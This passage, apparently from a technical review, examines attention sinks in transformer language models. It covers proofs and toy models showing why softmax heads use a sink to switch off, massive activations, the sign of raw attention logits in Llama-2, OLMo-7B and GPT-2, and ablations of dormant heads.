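Soft-capping limits the logits more smoothly, replacing each logit z with B × tanh(z/B). Small logits barely change, while very large ones level off near B or −B. The absolute level of the logits then matters, because the gap between two logits shrinks more when both are far from zero. With B = 50, logits of 11.5 and 0 become 11.3 and 0. If both start 100 lower, at −88.5 and −100, they become about −47.2 and −48.2, and the gap is only about 1. With soft-capping, pushing all of a head's logits far below zero would therefore make it harder for the head to switch off using a sink.

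### Why behaviour cannot reveal the sign

In an ordinary softmax head, two sets of logits that differ by a constant produce the same weights, output and predictions, apart from rounding, so no test of the model's behaviour can distinguish them. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, shows that subtracting the average logit from each logit in a row gives the same numbers as taking the logarithms of the weights and subtracting their average. The weights therefore fully determine the differences between logits, but not the average logit.

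Two common ways of displaying attention can make logits look negative when they are not. One subtracts the largest logit from every logit, and the other takes the logarithm of the attention weights. Neither can produce a positive number. In all three rows of the table at the start of this section, both methods would show about −11.5 for each ordinary token, even though the raw logits are 0, −11.5 and −1,011.5. To find the real sign, one has to compute the raw logits from the queries and keys, before any subtraction.

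The sign of its logits does not explain why a head switches off. In a model without rotary encoding or limits on its logits, a different key bias could reverse the sign without changing the head's behaviour. The absolute level of the logits has its own effect only if the architecture compares them with something that does not shift with them, such as a fixed extra term in the softmax denominator.

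## Proofs and toy models of a head that must switch off on cue

In a trained language model, it is hard to know whether a head needed to write nothing at a given token. Researchers have therefore built small tasks in which the head must write something at certain tokens and nothing at all the others. For some of these tasks, they can prove what every successful head has in common. They can also train small models on the tasks and see which solution the models learn.

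### A task with one trigger

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) defines a task that imitates heads such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Each text begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from the one after BOS through the trigger. At every other position it must output zero.

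The tokens in this task are vectors of numbers. The first three entries mark a token's type, with a 1 in the first entry for the BOS token, the second for the trigger, and the third for an ordinary token. The remaining entries, at least two, hold random content, except in the BOS token, where they are zero. If a text consists of a BOS token, the ordinary token (0, 0, 1, 0.4, −0.2) and the trigger (0, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.6), the correct output is zero at the first two positions and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at the trigger.

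A model's error is the largest distance between its output and the correct one over all possible texts and positions, so a model that is right only on average does not have a low error. Ran-Milo proves three theorems about this task:

1. Take a single softmax head and any small leftover weight ε. If the head's error is low enough, it gives the BOS token at least 1 − ε of its attention at every non-trigger position, in nearly all texts.
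2. Take several softmax layers in sequence. If the error is low enough, at least one layer gives the BOS token at least 1 − ε of its attention at one or more non-trigger positions after the first. This holds in nearly all texts where the trigger comes third or later.
3. A single head with ReLU attention can solve the task exactly while giving the BOS token no weight at all.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU attention applies it to each logit separately and divides by the number of tokens, so the weights need not sum to one. In the third theorem's solution, the trigger's query gives every token except BOS a logit of 1, so the head outputs the average. Every other query gives all tokens a logit of 0, so the weights are all zero and the head outputs nothing.

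### Why low error forces a sink

The proof of the first theorem relies on each token having only one value vector, which all later queries share. The head uses the values of ordinary tokens to compute its output at the trigger, so those values cannot be null. To switch off elsewhere, it has to shrink the attention weights on those tokens.

Let η be the model's error, and let each value vector include the effect of the output matrix. The following argument applies to positions before the trigger.

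1. At the first position, the head can read only the BOS token, which therefore has a weight of 1. The correct output is zero, so the BOS token's value has a length of at most η.
2. If the second token is an ordinary one, the head reads that token and BOS. The whole output has a length of at most η, and so does BOS's contribution. The ordinary token's contribution, its weight times its value, is therefore no longer than 2η.
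3. In a softmax, adding more tokens can only lower the existing weights. With a similar argument for pairs of tokens, this means that no ordinary token ever contributes more than 4η at another ordinary token's position.
4. Now suppose that the head often leaves a noticeable share of its attention on ordinary tokens. Then some of these tokens have a weight of at least γ, a fixed positive number, and their values can be no longer than 4η/γ. If η is 0.001 and γ is 0.1, for example, the limit is 0.04.
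5. So many tokens would have such short values that two of them would differ clearly in one content entry and agree in all the others. Place each of these two tokens between a BOS token and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But the head's output is almost entirely the trigger's value times the trigger's weight. Swapping one token for the other can change the length of that output but hardly its direction, so the head cannot get both answers right.

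The last step requires at least two content entries so that at least one of them points well away from the direction of the trigger's value.

The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger is the second token, the correct output is the trigger itself, so the trigger's value vector must have a length of at least 1 − 2η. At later positions the correct output is zero, so the trigger's weight there must be tiny. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the text, which reduces the problem to the case already solved.

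The argument works for any form of attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. Softmax meets both conditions. ReLU attention fails the first because all its weights can be zero, and Miller's modified softmax fails it because its weights can sum to nearly zero.

The result for several layers is much weaker. Its proof considers only the second token, whose content can reach the output at its own position only through the attention weight it gives itself in each layer. These weights multiply, so if the second token gives itself a weight of 10% in every layer, four layers pass on only 0.01% of its value, which is nearly zero even though no single layer has a strong sink. The theorem therefore applies only when the error is very small, and the allowed error shrinks with every added layer. It also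 covers only attention layers, without the residual stream or feed-forward networks of a standard transformer.

Ran-Milo trained small models on texts of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. With the trigger at position 8, a single softmax head gave nearly all its attention to BOS at every non-trigger position, and this barely varied across 1,000 test texts. A ReLU head reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on BOS. Larger models, which did have residual connections, followed the same pattern. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, every head had a sink. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, most of the evidence again pointed to sinks, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. The ReLU versions had no sinks.

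### Two solutions with opposite signs

The first theorem constrains the attention weights and therefore the logit gap. At the sixteenth token, for example, giving BOS 99% of the weight requires its logit to be about 7.3 above the other fifteen logits if those are equal. The theorem does not constrain the sign of any logit, as two simple solutions illustrate. Both set the BOS token's value to zero and every other token's value to that token's own vector.

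| Current token | Head A: BOS logit, other logits | Head B: BOS logit, other logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8, 0 | 0, −8 |
| Trigger | −8, 0 | 0, 8 |

At an ordinary token, both heads give BOS at least 99.5% of the attention weight. At the trigger, both give it about 0.03% or less and divide the rest evenly. Head A switches off by raising the BOS logit, and head B by lowering all the others. Their attention weights, outputs and error are the same, so no proof based on the error can distinguish them.

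### When a no-op needs a null value

In the trigger task, BOS needs a null value because the head must already output zero at the first position. Fesser and colleagues prove that any sufficiently concentrated no-op needs one. Suppose that the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, that no value vector is longer than V, and that the head's output has a length of at most δ. Then the length of the sink's value, vₛ, satisfies:

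‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The proof applies the triangle inequality once. The tokens other than the sink have a total weight of at most ε, so together they contribute a vector no longer than εV. They can cancel at most that much of the sink's contribution, so if the output is no longer than δ, the sink's contribution is no longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − ε, gives the bound.

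In the four-token example from the first section, ε is about 0.03, V is 5 and δ is about 0.23. The sink's value can then have a length of at most 0.39, and its actual length is 0.1. If the sink received only 60% of the attention, other values of length 5 could fully cancel a sink value of length 3.3. The lemma therefore rules out cancellation only when attention is already concentrated on the sink, and whether training concentrates it there has to be tested by experiment.

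Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 random tokens, each a vector with 64 entries. If a token pointed partly along a fixed direction, as about half did, the head had to output zero at that token. Otherwise it had to copy the token. In every run they tested, the head learned to use a sink whose value was nearly zero, rather than a spread of values that cancelled.

The sink formed fastest when the head had to output zero at about half the tokens, and more slowly when it had to do so at only 10%. Sinks also formed when the head only had to shrink its output at the marked tokens, not bring it to zero.

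In a related experiment, the researchers supplied a token that the head could use as a sink and did not score the output at that token's position. Tokens that required a no-op gave the sink 99.29% of their attention on average, while tokens that required an update gave it 1.22%. If 31 other tokens had equal logits, the sink's logit would be about 8.4 higher than theirs at 99.29% attention. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary value vectors.

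They then changed the sink's value in the trained head without changing the attention weights. Setting it to exactly zero left the mean squared error at 0.019. Replacing it with the value of an ordinary token raised the error to 0.500, mostly by disturbing the tokens that needed a no-op. In a separate test, removing the sink and sharing its weight among the remaining tokens raised the error to 0.144. In this model, the sink's null value switched the head off, and the remaining values did not cancel well enough to replace it. However, the set-up made a sink easy to learn because it included a token with no other use.

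### Abstaining by averaging

One objection to Miller's complaint about softmax is that a head can already switch off by attending evenly to all tokens. A query close to zero gives every token a logit close to zero, so the head outputs the plain average of the values. If the values point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. This would not require a sink, a logit gap or negative logits.

Its first requirement is a long text. The average of n unrelated vectors of length 5 has a typical length of 5/√n:

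| Tokens read | Typical length of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 625 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

If the residual stream has a length of 20, as in the earlier example, the head has to average over about 625 tokens before its output falls to 0.2, or 1% of that length. A null sink with 99% of the attention keeps the output at or below 0.05 for a text of any length, provided the gap is wide enough. Averaging works especially poorly near the start of a text, where there are few values to cancel out.

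The values must also have little in common. If their average cosine similarity is 0.1, the length of their average stays at or above about 1.6, however many tokens the head reads. Because the attention weights sum to one, a fixed bias can subtract a shared part from the output if that part is the same in every text. But a fixed bias cannot remove a part that varies from text to text, such as one that reflects the text's subject.

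The trigger task meets neither requirement. The head must be off from the second token on, and the worst-case error covers texts whose tokens all have similar content. Ordinary tokens also share a 1 in their third entry, which appears in the correct output at the trigger. If the head uses the tokens' own vectors as values, averaging any number of ordinary tokens leaves that 1 almost unchanged.

Averaging works better in the task with 32 random tokens, since the tokens point in unrelated directions. But an even average would leave each entry of the output with a variance of about 1/32, or 0.03, where the correct answer is zero. A null sink can reduce this error much further, which helps explain why one formed during training. Averaging is still a plausible way for a head to keep its output near zero in long texts with varied values, especially if the small leftover output does little harm.

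### How the gap grows during training

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how a sink develops in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, using a toy language task called Bigram-Backcopy. Its texts use 64 characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after "t", "e" or a space, which act as triggers, the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "h" follows "ht".

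The researchers trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward network, and each came to handle a different part of the task. When they zeroed the head's output, the model copied worse than random guessing, but its other predictions did not get worse. When they zeroed the feed-forward network, the other predictions became almost as bad as random guessing. At non-trigger characters, the head gave most of its attention to the BOS token, whose value vector had become small.

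Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after 1,000 training steps, but the gap between BOS's logit and the average of the others kept widening, and BOS's value kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. When BOS has a harmless value, moving attention to it removes unwanted contributions from other tokens, so training raises its logit. As BOS receives more attention, any harmful part of its value disrupts the output more, so training removes that part.

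To analyse this process, they simplified the model. They fixed everything except BOS's value and the logits that non-trigger characters give to BOS, and set all the other logits at those characters to zero. If BOS's value is harmless and stays fixed, its logit α after training time t is:

α(t) = ½ ln t + a bounded term

The factor of one half comes from the way the loss depends on the leftover weight. When α is large, the other tokens share a weight roughly proportional to exp(−α). Their unwanted contribution shifts the model's predictions by a proportional amount, and the loss increases with the square of that shift, so it is proportional to exp(−2α). The gradient has the same form:

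dα/dt = C exp(−2α), which gives α = ½ ln(2Ct + constant)

The gap grows without limit, as Bondarenko and colleagues predicted, but very slowly. Training ten times as long adds only 1.15 to the gap, and doubling it from 7 to 14 would take about 1.2 million times as much training. The theorem describes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whereas the full toy model was trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. In that model the gap grew roughly with the logarithm of time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then grew faster, and levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

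A second part of the theorem holds α fixed and tracks how BOS's value changes. If α is large, the value moves towards a vector whose entries are all nearly equal. Such a vector is harmless here because it adds the same number to the score of every possible next character, and the softmax that turns those scores into probabilities is also unaffected by a constant shift. With 64 characters and random starting entries, the value shrinks to about an eighth of its original length.

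The simplified model cannot show whether a head raises BOS's logit or lowers the others. It fixes the other logits at zero, so α is both BOS's logit and the gap between BOS and the rest. The growth curve for the full toy model has the same limitation, because it shows only the difference between BOS's logit and the average of the others.

The simplified model also doesn't need a large gap to reach the lowest possible loss. Guo and colleagues prove that it can do so at every value of α, including zero. When α is zero, BOS receives the same weight as each other token, and its value cancels their combined contribution. This is possible because the analysis assumes that the count of each character never changes. In real texts the counts vary, so one fixed value cannot cancel the combined contribution every time. That may be why the models they trained tended to end with a large gap.

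Replacing softmax with ReLU attention stopped the reinforcement. The model learned both kinds of prediction within about 200 steps, but BOS's logit did not rise and its value did not shrink. This agrees with the ReLU solution to the trigger task, in which the head can switch off without attending to any token.

### Sinks without outliers

Deeper models trained on Bigram-Backcopy provide a test of the proposal in *Quantizable Transformers* that idle heads create outliers. In models with three or more layers, Guo and colleagues found that BOS's residual stream had a much larger norm than that of other tokens, a pattern closely related to massive activations. This norm grew linearly when they trained with Adam, but when they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the unusually large norm disappeared while the attention sinks remained.

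The difference between the two algorithms suggests an explanation. SGD changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a small gradient that keeps the same sign can still produce a full-sized step. As the norm of BOS's residual stream grows, layer normalisation makes further growth less useful, and the gradient shrinks. Growth then almost stops under SGD but continues at a steady rate under Adam.

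Guo and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism and support it with another simplified model. In that model, the length grows under plain gradient descent no faster than roughly the eighth root of training time, apart from a logarithmic factor. At that rate, training 100 times as long would not quite double the length.

The SGD result weakens the proposed link from no-ops to outliers, because it shows that a head can have a sink without the peaks and that the training algorithm helps determine whether the peaks appear. In the task with 32 random tokens, Fesser and colleagues found signs of the other route to a wide gap. The combined query-key matrix developed one especially strong direction, which was much weaker in a control model where switching off was almost never required.

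When Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of a model trained with Adam, the peak vanished, and the attention logits and BOS's value in the middle layer returned to normal levels. Idle heads may therefore come to depend on outliers they do not strictly need. The evidence comes from very small models, and a large language model trained with SGD might behave differently.

### Concentration without a need for silence

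Attention may also concentrate on one token for a reason unrelated to switching the head off. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that training a softmax together with the values it weights favours a single token even when the task does not. They reduce a head to one query with trainable logits and values, and train its output to point in a fixed direction. Uniform attention would solve this task as long as the average of the values points in that direction.

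But if one token's value starts out slightly more useful than the rest, training raises its weight. The higher weight gives its value larger updates, which make it more useful still. Varre and colleagues prove that, with equal initial logits and a logistic loss (standard for classification), the token whose value is most useful at the start always stays ahead and its weight approaches 1. The guaranteed gap could be very modest, because their bound grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of training time.

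The effect depends on how long the gradient lasts. With a logistic loss, the gradient fades slowly enough for its total effect to grow without limit. With squared error, training converges faster and the attention concentrates only partly. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid or ReLU applied to each logit separately removed the effect, because these functions do not force the tokens' attention weights to sum to a fixed total.

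Their equations also imply that the average logit stays at zero throughout training, because the logits start at zero and their changes sum to zero. If one token's logit ends up 11.5 above the average of 1,000 others, it is about 11.49 and the others average about −0.01, so nearly all the gap comes from raising that one logit. In a real head, many queries share the same query and key matrices, so the split between raising one logit and lowering the others could be quite different. Adam could also change the split, because it tends to equalise step sizes. If the logits were free parameters, this could make the others fall about as fast as the top one rises.

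This account fits a no-op poorly, though, because the winning token's value grows as training continues, whereas the sink of a switched-off head has a value near zero. The proof also requires the output to have a fixed, non-zero direction. The account better describes a head that adds the same useful vector at many positions, as happens with some of the deeper sinks in DINOv2-G.

Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on random tokens followed by a pair that the model could predict from an earlier occurrence. They counted heads that gave the first token more than 90% of their attention at the random positions. Such heads were more common when the attention weights were positive and had to sum to one. This result does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a copying head has nothing to copy at a random token and may need to switch off there.

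A second experiment removed that ambiguity. Each text belonged to one of several classes, and any single token was enough to identify the class, so every attention pattern could solve the task. A one-layer softmax model with one head still relied so heavily on a few tokens that altering one of them could easily change its prediction. This weakness faded with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

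Concentrated attention alone is therefore not evidence that a head needs to switch off. But optimisation cannot replace need as the explanation in the trigger task, because Ran-Milo's first theorem applies to every accurate softmax head, however it was trained.

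## What the logits of trained models look like

Measurements are needed to determine whether heads in a trained language model open the logit gap by raising the sink's logit or by lowering the others, since the proofs and toy models don't show which happens. Studies of attention sinks plot raw logits, gaps between logits, and attention weights, which are easy to confuse, but only raw logits show whether a logit is positive or negative.

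### A short key at a small angle

Gu and colleagues plotted raw scores in Llama-3-8B, along with the quantities that determine them. A logit depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle θ between them:

z = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d

From the early layers onwards, the first token has a much longer residual-stream vector than other tokens, but much shorter keys and values. Despite its short key, its dot product with a typical query is far larger than any other token's, because the angle between its key and the query is small. The cosine of a small angle is positive, so the raw logit of this token, the attention sink, is typically positive.

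With invented lengths and angles, and d = 128 as in Llama-3-8B, a query of length 20 gives these logits:

| Key | Length | Cosine with the query | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 5 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary token | 20 | −0.1 | −3.5 |

The gap between the sink's logit and those of ordinary tokens is 9.7, enough for the sink to get 99% of the attention when there are about 170 ordinary tokens. The sink's key is short, so its logit would be only 8.8 even if the key pointed in exactly the same direction as the query. A much wider gap therefore requires ordinary keys that point away from the query.

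A short key also keeps the sink's logit steady across queries. If two queries differ by a vector δ, their logits for a key k differ by δ · k / √d. The largest change a given δ can cause is proportional to the key's length, so in this example it is four times smaller for the sink than for an ordinary token.

Gu and colleagues measured the angles after applying the rotary encoding to the queries and keys, so the alignment they found includes the effect of position.

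### How a massive activation produces that key

Normalisation explains how the first token can have both a long residual-stream vector and a short key. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the steps in Llama-2-7B. They call a residual-stream entry massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in only two of the model's 4,096 entries, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

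The route from such an entry to the sink's key has four steps:

1. An early feed-forward network writes the large entries. In the related Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues removed the first token's unusually long vector by zeroing the feed-forward output of either of the first two layers.
2. Before the next attention heads read the vector, the model divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose two entries are 2,600 and −1,500 and the other 4,094 have size 0.2. The root mean square is about 47, so the two large entries become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. In an ordinary token whose entries all have size 0.2, they would become 1.
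3. The model multiplies each entry by a learned gain and applies the key matrix. Since only two entries still matter, the key is close to a fixed combination of two learned vectors, whatever the first word was.
4. Most queries point in roughly the direction of that key, which gives the sink its high logit.

The division in the second step gives every token's vector the same length, 64 in a model with 4,096 entries. A massive activation therefore changes the direction of the normalised vector but not its length. The length of the key then depends on the gains and key weights at the two large entries, which training can make small. The same applies to the value vector.

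When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy evidently depends on these entries but only slightly on how they vary from text to text, which fits a key that is nearly constant.

This dependence varies widely between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing test on more models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B may have another way to produce a sink, or losing the sink may affect them less. We can't tell which from perplexity alone.

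Sinks do not seem to require normalisation either. Owen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, replacing every normalisation layer with a tanh function. Tanh acts on each entry separately and levels off for large inputs, so a massive entry cannot shrink the others as it does in the second step. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47 and attention became less concentrated, but sinks remained. The four steps are therefore a common way to produce the sink's key, but not the only way.

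Text that repeats one token shows why the sink's key must differ from the others. Gu and colleagues proved that in models with rotary encoding, every copy of the token has the same residual-stream vector, so every copy gets massive activations. No copy's key stands out, and the share of heads with a first-token sink in Llama-3-8B falls from 99% on ordinary text to zero. The copies also share a value vector, so each head outputs that vector however it divides its attention. If that vector is as short as a sink's value vector usually is, the head is dormant without any logit gap.

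### The sign of raw logits

The clearest published evidence on the sign of the logits comes from Sun and colleagues, who plotted raw logits averaged over all the heads in a layer. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Phi-2, many logits were negative in the layers after massive activations appeared. Most of these were for ordinary keys, while the logits for sink tokens' keys were slightly positive. *House of Cards* (2024) describes the same pattern in terms of angles. Queries tend to have a positive cosine with sink keys and a negative cosine with other keys.

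These plots support part of the popular account, because ordinary tokens in real models often have negative logits. They do not support the claim that every logit goes far below zero, because the sink's logit stays positive. If the sink's logit is only slightly positive, the other logits have to be negative for the sink to get nearly all the attention. With a sink at 1 and 100 other tokens, a head needs a gap of 9.2 to put 99% of its attention on the sink, so the other logits must average roughly −8, which is well below zero but hardly extreme.

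Averaging logits over heads makes their sign hard to interpret. Suppose one head has a logit of 9 on the sink token and 0 on the other tokens, while a second has −20 on the sink and −29 on the others. The two heads have the same gap and the same attention weights. Their average has the sink at −5.5 and the others at −14.5. The gap is still 9, but every averaged logit is negative because of the second head alone. An average can also mix dormant heads with active ones.

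Guo and colleagues examined one head in Llama-3.1-8B that shows a different pattern. Head 31 of the first layer has a sink at the BOS token, whose value vector is near zero. Every token's query aligned strongly with the BOS token's key and was nearly perpendicular to all other keys. The gap between the sink logit and the others therefore comes mainly from a high sink logit, while the other logits are comparatively close to zero. However, nearly perpendicular vectors can still have a non-negligible dot product. If the query and key each have length 20 and d = 128, a cosine of −0.05 gives a logit of −1.8.

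This head also has its sink before any massive activations exist, because the early feed-forward networks that produce them come after it. A head can therefore have a sink without massive activations or strongly negative logits.

### OLMo-7B during and after training

Guo and colleagues tracked the gap through the training of OLMo-7B, using intermediate versions released by its developers. They gave each version the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and examined layer 24. OLMo has no BOS token, so the first word and a full stop served as sinks. The combined attention weight on these two tokens, averaged over the layer's heads, rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1.

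The gap between the sink's logit and the average logit of the other tokens grew roughly with the logarithm of training time between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the sinks' value vectors shrank. This matches the mutual reinforcement in the researchers' toy model, where a theorem predicts logarithmic growth. But they rated the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models as inconclusive. They had only four versions of the model, at 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps, too few to distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.

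In the same measurements on 128 Wikipedia excerpts, each cut to eight tokens, the gap again rose as the sink formed, but then roughly levelled off. Of the two most attended tokens, only the first had an unusually short value vector. These results support the claim that the gap widens during training, but not that it keeps widening. The curves show only differences between logits, so they don't show whether the sink's logit rose or the others fell.

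For the finished model, Guo and colleagues did plot raw logits. They added one of 128 randomly chosen tokens to the end of the same two sentences, computed the logits between this last token's query and every key, and pooled the results from all the heads in layer 24. The logits of the two sinks varied much less than those of the other tokens, a pattern they call sink-logits concentration. They discuss the spread of the logits but not their sign. They also define a logit without dividing by √d, which affects its size but not its sign.

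The sink logits vary little even across all heads and queries together, so they must also vary little within a typical head. The wider spread for ordinary tokens could come from differences between heads, between the words in the prompt, or between queries. It therefore does not show that any one head's content logits (its logits for tokens other than the sink) change much from query to query.

### Does the sink set a threshold?

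A nearly constant sink logit suggests a simple way for a head to switch on and off. Let s be the sink's logit and let c be the combined level of the content logits:

c = ln(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens except the sink)

The sink's attention weight is then 1 / (1 + exp(c − s)). If s is fixed, whether the head is on or off depends only on c. Suppose s is 2 and 1,000 other tokens have logits of −9.5. Then c is about −2.6, and the sink gets 99% of the attention. If one token matches the query and its logit rises to 2, the sink's share falls to about half. If its logit rises to 6.6, the matching token gets about 99%, and the head writes that token's value to the residual stream. In such a head, the sink's logit would act as a threshold for the content logits.

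The OLMo result fits this account but does not establish it, because it may describe only dormant queries. The two sinks already received over 90% of the layer's attention on the original prompt, and a random token after two complete sentences is unlikely to activate most heads. In Guo and colleagues' simplified toy model, the sink logits are nearly equal only across queries that should leave the head dormant. At a trigger, they assume that the sink's logit is zero and the copied token's logit is high. A real head could likewise become active partly because its sink's logit falls. A layer-wide plot of 128 queries could easily hide a few such cases, and results from one layer and one prompt may not hold for the rest of the model.

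### Which weights produce GPT-2's sink

In GPT-2, researchers have traced a large, constant part of the sink's advantage to particular weights. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias to each query and each key, so the query at position i is xᵢW_Q + b_Q and the key at position j is xⱼW_K + b_K, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the normalised residual-stream vectors. Their dot product has four terms:

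| Term | Depends on | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) | Query token and key token | Can favour different tokens for different queries |
| (xᵢW_Q) · b_K | Query token only | None, since it is the same for every key |
| b_Q · (xⱼW_K) | Key token only | Favours the same tokens for every query |
| b_Q · b_K | Neither | None |

In most of the deeper layers, the third term is much larger at the first position than elsewhere. It gives the first token the same advantage with every query, which could produce a steady sink logit like the one in OLMo. But OLMo has a different architecture, and in GPT-2 the first term can still make the total vary.

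The advantage begins with the position vector that GPT-2 adds to the first token. The first layer's feed-forward network turns this vector into a signal with three massive entries, at indices 138, 378 and 447. The key matrix then converts the signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. At other positions, the corresponding vectors point mostly away from the query bias.

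Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from ordinary English, mathematics problems and code. They changed one component at a time and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
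| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same place in the network | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the first position and hardly on which token is there. It also depends on the processed signal, since swapping the raw vectors after the feed-forward network had run made almost no difference. Removing the query biases still left an attention weight of 0.251 on the first position, far above the 0.034 that uniform attention would give, so other parts of the model must contribute to the sink.

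These measurements cannot show whether the logits are positive or negative, because the table contains attention weights, and in their plot of the third term the researchers set the lowest value in each text and head to zero.

The circuit is also specific to this architecture. Many models with sinks lack query biases, and others have no feed-forward networks or no position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can produce a sink from whatever components are available. A different model could therefore reach the same gap with quite different raw logits.

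### Why a negative logit is not an off switch

The studies measured different quantities, and only some of them bear on the sign.

| Study | Model | What it plots | Evidence on sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Raw dot products, angles and lengths | Sink typically positive |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2, Phi-2 and others | Raw logits averaged over heads | Sink slightly positive, many others negative |
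| Guo and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Gaps during training, raw logits afterwards | Discusses spread, not sign |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | GPT-2 | Attention weights and one re-centred logit term | None |
| Owen and colleagues | GPT-2 and a Llama-style model | Averaged maps, described as both weights and logits | Unclear |

Even a clearly negative raw logit would not show that a head is off. In GPT-2, for instance, the second and fourth terms of the dot product can make every logit for a query negative without changing the attention weights.

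Negative logits may also be just as common when the head is on. A head that reads one matching token must still ignore all the unrelated ones, so their logits have to be low in both states. Take a head with a sink, one token that sometimes matches the query, and 1,000 unrelated tokens:

| Token | Logit when dormant | Logit when active |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 2 | 2 |
| Possible match | −10 | 7 |
| Each unrelated token | −10 | −10 |

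The sink gets 99% of the attention when the head is dormant, and the matching token gets 99% when it is active. Yet the average logit of all tokens except the sink barely changes, from −10 to −9.98. A change in one token's logit turns the head on, but a researcher who saw only the dormant case might think the thousand negative logits control whether the head is active.

GPT-2's query bias is a reason to expect negative logits whether a head is dormant or active. The position signals of later tokens mostly point away from the bias, so it tends to lower those tokens' logits. This reduction is the same for every query, so it cannot by itself explain why the head is dormant on one query and active on another.

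### The comparison that would decide

One could find out what switches a head off by comparing its raw logits on dormant and active queries. Guo and colleagues identified a suitable candidate in Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16, which is mostly dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code. For each query, one would measure the length of the head's output, the sink's logit s, the combined content level c, and the typical logit of an unrelated token. One would use the output length to identify dormant queries without relying on the attention weights. The queries should come from similar positions in their texts, because c rises with the number of tokens even if no individual logit changes.

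If the sink logit s stays the same and the logits of only a few matching tokens rise when the head becomes active, the sink acts as a threshold. If s is higher on dormant queries while the content logits stay the same, the head switches off by raising the sink logit. The strongest support for the idea that heads switch off by pushing logits down would be a sharp drop in nearly all the content logits on dormant queries while s does not drop, though even this would matter only because it widens the gap to the sink.

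None of the studies in the table reports this comparison. For the Llama-2-7B head, Guo and colleagues show the attention weights and how much worse the model predicts without the head, but not the head's raw logits in the two states. The comparison may appear elsewhere in the large literature on attention sinks. Making it requires no retraining, because the weights of Llama-2-7B are public and a researcher can save the queries and keys while running the model on both kinds of text.

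## Interventions on heads that appear to be off

A head that attends mostly to a sink looks idle in a plot of its attention weights, but the plot can't show whether the model would predict worse without it. Researchers test this by changing one part of a trained model and measuring the effect. They have deleted heads' outputs, changed the value vector at the sink, blocked attention to the sink, and removed neurons that influence a head's query.

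### One head on prose and on code

Guo and colleagues tested head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B, counting both from zero. They set the head's value vectors to zero, so its output was zero regardless of its attention weights, and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. The loss rose clearly on code from GitHub but barely changed on Wikipedia articles. This is consistent with the attention weights, since the head attends mostly to the sink in the Wikipedia samples but not in the code samples.

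Removing a head that never did anything would not affect the model's performance on either kind of text, and a deletion that damaged the model generally would hurt performance on both. The difference in results suggests that the head is off only temporarily, depending on the input. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the conditions that activate it are easy to interpret, but they report that many other heads also depend on context.

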